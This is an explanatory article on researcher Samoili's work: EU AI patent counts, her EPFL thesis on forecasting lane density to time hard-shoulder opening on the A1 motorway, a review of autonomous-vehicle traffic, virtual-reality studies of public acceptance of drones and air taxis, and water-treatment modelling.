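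*Owning the Intelligence* gives more recent patent figures. It counts 2,693 organisations with AI patents in the EU between 2010 and 2023, more than Japan's 2,092, but the EU organisations obtained only 16,689 patents, less than half of Japan's 36,436. The US had 80,371 and China 220,463, about 13 times the EU total. The number of patents is also an imperfect measure, because other inventors cite American patents more than Chinese ones. Whether measured by patent numbers or citations, Europe looks weaker than its 13% share of the world's AI organisations would suggest.

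## Research on traffic, air mobility and water treatment

Samoili's research outside AI begins with her doctoral thesis on motorway lanes. EPFL restricts access to the thesis, but the abstract is public. She and her two thesis directors also described most of the work in open conference papers.

When a motorway is busy, its operator can open an extra lane, often the hard shoulder, which is normally kept clear for breakdowns. This adds capacity without the cost of widening the road, but it is hard to time. A queue will already have formed if the operator opens the lane too late, while opening it too early means paying to run a lane that few drivers need and leaving broken-down cars with nowhere to stop.

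The test site was the A1 between Geneva and Lausanne, which has two ordinary lanes in each direction. It carried 88,500 vehicles on an average working day in 2008, and its hard-shoulder system started in 2010. Samoili, Dumont and Geroliminis (2015) explain in *Dynamic Predictive Control Algorithm for Hard Shoulder Running Highways* that the speed limit falls from 120 to 100 km/h when the shoulder is open. The system has thresholds for speed and density, but in practice it only provides recommendations to the control-room staff, who decide when to open the shoulder.

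Radar sensors at four points, two in each direction, measured the traffic and speed in each lane. The team used data from March and May of 2013 and 2014, left out holidays and days with accidents, and grouped the rest into three-minute intervals.

### Finding the traffic states

The first of the thesis's three levels uses clustering, which groups similar observations without being given any labelled examples. In the best-known method, k-means, each group has a centre, and each observation pulls the nearest centre towards it. With data that fluctuates as fast as traffic, k-means can settle on a poor grouping. The team therefore used an algorithm called neural gas, in which each observation pulls on all the centres:

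$$\Delta w_i=\varepsilon\,h_\lambda(r_i)\,(v-w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a centre, $\varepsilon$ sets the step size, and $v$ is an observation, such as the densities and speeds of three lanes in one interval. The rank $r_i$ is 0 for the nearest centre, 1 for the next and so on, and the weight $h_\lambda$ shrinks as the rank rises. The algorithm gradually reduces $\lambda$ until only the nearest centre moves, as in k-means.

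The three resulting traffic states were free flow, saturated and congested. In a separate clustering by time of day and density, the morning peak ran from 6:45 to 9:30 and the evening peak from 15:00 to 20:00.

The saturated state matters most to an operator because it comes just before congestion. The team took the densities between the first saturated observation and the first congested one as candidate thresholds for opening the hard shoulder, and the densities at which congested traffic returned to the saturated state as candidates for closing it.

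This scheme assumes that congestion always follows once free-flowing traffic becomes saturated. That simplifies the search for a threshold, but it excludes brief build-ups that clear by themselves, when opening the lane would waste money.

The team calls its definition of the traffic states "unbiased", but someone has to set the number of groups for neural gas. *Dynamic Modeling Of Lane Distribution Impact In Complex Freeways* (Samoili, Dumont and Geroliminis, 2014), an earlier analysis of Interstate 5 in San Diego, used a different clustering method and only two states, congested and not congested. People also had to set the number of groups for the topic model behind Samoili's later AI map.

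### Forecasting how traffic divides between lanes

The second level forecasts each lane's share of the traffic. Its main measure is the lane density distribution ratio (LDDR), the density of one lane divided by the total density of all lanes in that direction:

$$\text{LDDR}_i=\frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}$$

Density, $\rho$, is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane. If the left lane has 10 vehicles per kilometre and the right lane has 30, the left lane's ratio is 25%. The team preferred density to flow, the number of vehicles passing per hour, because the same flow can occur on a fast, fairly empty road and on a slow, crowded one, whereas density keeps rising as the road fills.

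In free flow on the A1, the right lane had between 65% and 95% of the density. The left lane stayed underused until congestion began, when the two lanes evened out. The team concluded that congestion spreads from right to left at the start of a peak and recedes from left to right at the end. The 2015 paper's abstract gives the opposite direction for the start of the peak, but the paper's results and conclusions support right to left.

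The authors suggest that drivers' destinations may explain the preference for the right lane. The rule of keeping right except to overtake would have the same effect in light traffic.

A growing share of traffic in the left lane is therefore a sign of coming congestion. The team built separate regression models for congested and uncongested traffic. The static models estimate current conditions for systems that react to traffic. The dynamic models forecast the next three-minute interval so operators can act before a queue forms.

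| Model | Quantity estimated | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| Static, congested or saturated | Left lane's share of density | 0.84 |
| Static, uncongested | Right lane's share of density | 0.92 |
| Dynamic, congested or saturated | Left lane's share in three minutes | 0.81 |
| Dynamic, uncongested | Left lane's density in three minutes | 0.79 |

Adjusted R² measures how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. A simpler version of the dynamic model for congested traffic, from Samoili, Geroliminis and Dumont, in *Stochastic Modeling of Lane Distribution for Congested Highways*, also has an adjusted R² of 0.81:

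$$\text{LDDR}_L(t+1)=0.43+0.15\,\rho_L-0.45\,F_R-2.67\,\dot v_L+0.01\,n$$

The model forecasts the left lane's share just before the hard-shoulder section from four current measurements. Inside the section, it uses the left lane's density, $\rho_L$, and the right lane's share of the flow, $F_R$. Before the section, it uses the rate at which the left lane's speed is changing, $\dot v_L$. The fourth measurement, $n$, is 1 if the hard shoulder is open and 0 if it is closed. The forecast share rises if the left lane gets denser inside the section or slows down before it.

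The model forecasts how density divides between lanes, not total density, so the tiny weight on $n$ is not evidence that opening the hard shoulder has little effect on congestion. Operators also tend to open the lane when traffic is already heavy, so comparing open and closed periods would not isolate the effect of opening it.

The good fit is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because Samoili and colleagues measured it on the same observations they used to estimate the models and report no test on other days. They also don't compare the dynamic models with the simplest forecast, that the next three minutes will be like the last three. That forecast might also do well, since traffic often changes little in so short a time.

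The thesis abstract calls the LDDR "site-independent". Analysts can calculate it for any road with several lanes, and Samoili used it in both San Diego and Switzerland. But the lane that fills first may differ from road to road, so a warning sign that works on the A1 may not work elsewhere. The 2015 paper lists tests on other kinds of network as future work.

### Choosing when to open the lane

The third level turns the forecasts into opening thresholds. According to the abstract published by EPFL, the thresholds are chosen to maximize the number of vehicles passing through each lane and minimize operating costs. These aims conflict, so the method produces a set of "Pareto optimal" thresholds instead of a single answer. No threshold in the set can be improved on in one respect without doing worse in the other.

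Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator compares three thresholds:

- A lets 3,900 vehicles an hour through and costs 900 francs a day.
- B lets 3,700 through and costs 600 francs.
- C lets 3,600 through and costs 700 francs.

C can be ruled out because B carries more traffic for less money. The choice between A and B depends on whether the operator thinks another 200 vehicles an hour are worth 300 francs a day.

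The aims changed while Samoili was working on this part. In their shorter account, Samoili and colleagues wrote that the optimisation was still under way and was meant to reduce delays by lowering the density in each lane. They planned to test the thresholds in a simulation before a field trial. The thesis abstract reports a simulation but no field trial. It gives no threshold values or estimate of the time drivers would save, so the public record doesn't show whether the method would have done better than the control-room staff.

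### Autonomous vehicles on motorways

Models based on human drivers may stop working once some cars drive themselves. Samoili and Menendez addressed this problem in a 2016 paper. It is a literature review and research plan, and presents no new data or model. They used the US road-safety agency's automation scale of the time, which ran from level 0 (no automation) to level 4 (the car drives the whole journey itself).

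They found that existing studies each covered only one or two levels of automation, although real traffic would mix several. In those studies, a small share of cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front, did not increase road capacity. Automated vehicles began to affect capacity when they made up about 40% to 50% of traffic.

Samoili and Menendez proposed new models of mixed traffic that would include its distribution across lanes, the subject of Samoili's thesis. They also suggested moving some decisions from central control rooms to roadside equipment that communicates with the cars, so that measures such as opening a hard shoulder could take effect sooner. They expected fully autonomous vehicles to prevail on the roads within two decades, or by about 2036.

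### Public acceptance of drones and air taxis

At Iscte, Samoili has studied whether people will accept drones and air taxis. Her two virtual-reality papers come from ImAFUSA, an EU project on the effects of urban air services, including noise, safety and visual pollution. The project also planned three public events in Athens to collect people's reactions, according to *Planning for socially acceptable urban air mobility*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

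Visual pollution is the unpleasant effect that man-made objects or their movement can have on people who see them. *What makes Innovative Air Mobility visually pollutant?* (Aniceto, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) is a focus-group study from the same project that did not involve Samoili. Its participants mentioned the colour, size, altitude and number of drones, but also non-visual factors, namely noise and the purpose of the flight. The Iscte researchers simulated air mobility services because few people have seen them in operation.

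In *Decoding societal acceptance of innovative air mobility (IAM) via virtual reality simulations*, Samoili, Eleftherakis and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of acceptance beyond the ratings people give. The team, led by Samoili, showed participants drones and electric air taxis in virtual urban and rural scenes, varying the type of aircraft, its flight path and whether participants could hear it.

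The team measured acceptance by using software to score how positive or negative each sentence of the participants' spoken comments was, and by having participants click to mark periods when they found the sight or sound intolerable. The team then used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict those periods from biometric data recorded during the sessions, and reports that the predictions performed strongly.

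Participants were most accepting of drones that carry sensors, and their comments about passenger aircraft were less positive. English speakers seemed more willing than other participants to approve of the flights. The authors suggest that English speakers may have seen drones more often, or that the difference may be linguistic. A linguistic difference would be a problem for both the finding and the method, because software may score the same opinion differently in two languages.

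*How many flights in U-space are socially acceptable?* (McLeod, Lopes and colleagues, 2025), on which Samoili is the fifth of six authors, tested 100 people in sessions of about an hour. U-space is the European system for managing drone traffic. The participants saw sensing, cargo and passenger aircraft in urban and rural settings and rated them every minute on a scale of smiley faces. An interviewer also asked questions aloud and wrote down the answers.

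Participants would accept markedly different numbers of drones in urban and rural scenes. Sensing drones were again the most acceptable. Cargo drones were generally more acceptable in rural scenes, probably because participants saw more benefit from deliveries there, although some doubted that the benefit was worth the noise and loss of privacy.

The sensing drones were also smaller, so they may have been popular as much for their size as for their purpose. McLeod and colleagues recognise that size and purpose are connected. To separate their effects, researchers would have to show people the same aircraft with different stated purposes.

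The two studies' findings on sensing drones agree, but they may not be independent, because both studies used ImAFUSA's virtual-reality work and their published abstracts don't show whether they had the same participants. CORDIS's *Impact and capacity Assessment Framework for U-space Societal Acceptance* gives the project's original target as 300 virtual-reality participants, which is three times the number in the study by McLeod and colleagues. An hour in a headset may also be a poor guide to how people would feel about daily flights over their homes.

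### Water treatment

Samoili has also co-written papers on water treatment and environmental health, all with Stefanos Giannakis. According to her Iscte profile, she contributed modelling and meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from earlier studies. She was first author of a 2022 paper on predicting how well solar disinfection, which uses sunlight to make water safer to drink, kills *E. coli*. She was third author of a 2021 paper that introduced a measure of how suitable different parts of the world are for the technique. That paper has 54 Google Scholar citations, more than any of her traffic papers. Her other work with Giannakis includes a meta-analysis of research on chemical water treatment and a review of four decades of treatment with light-activated catalysts.
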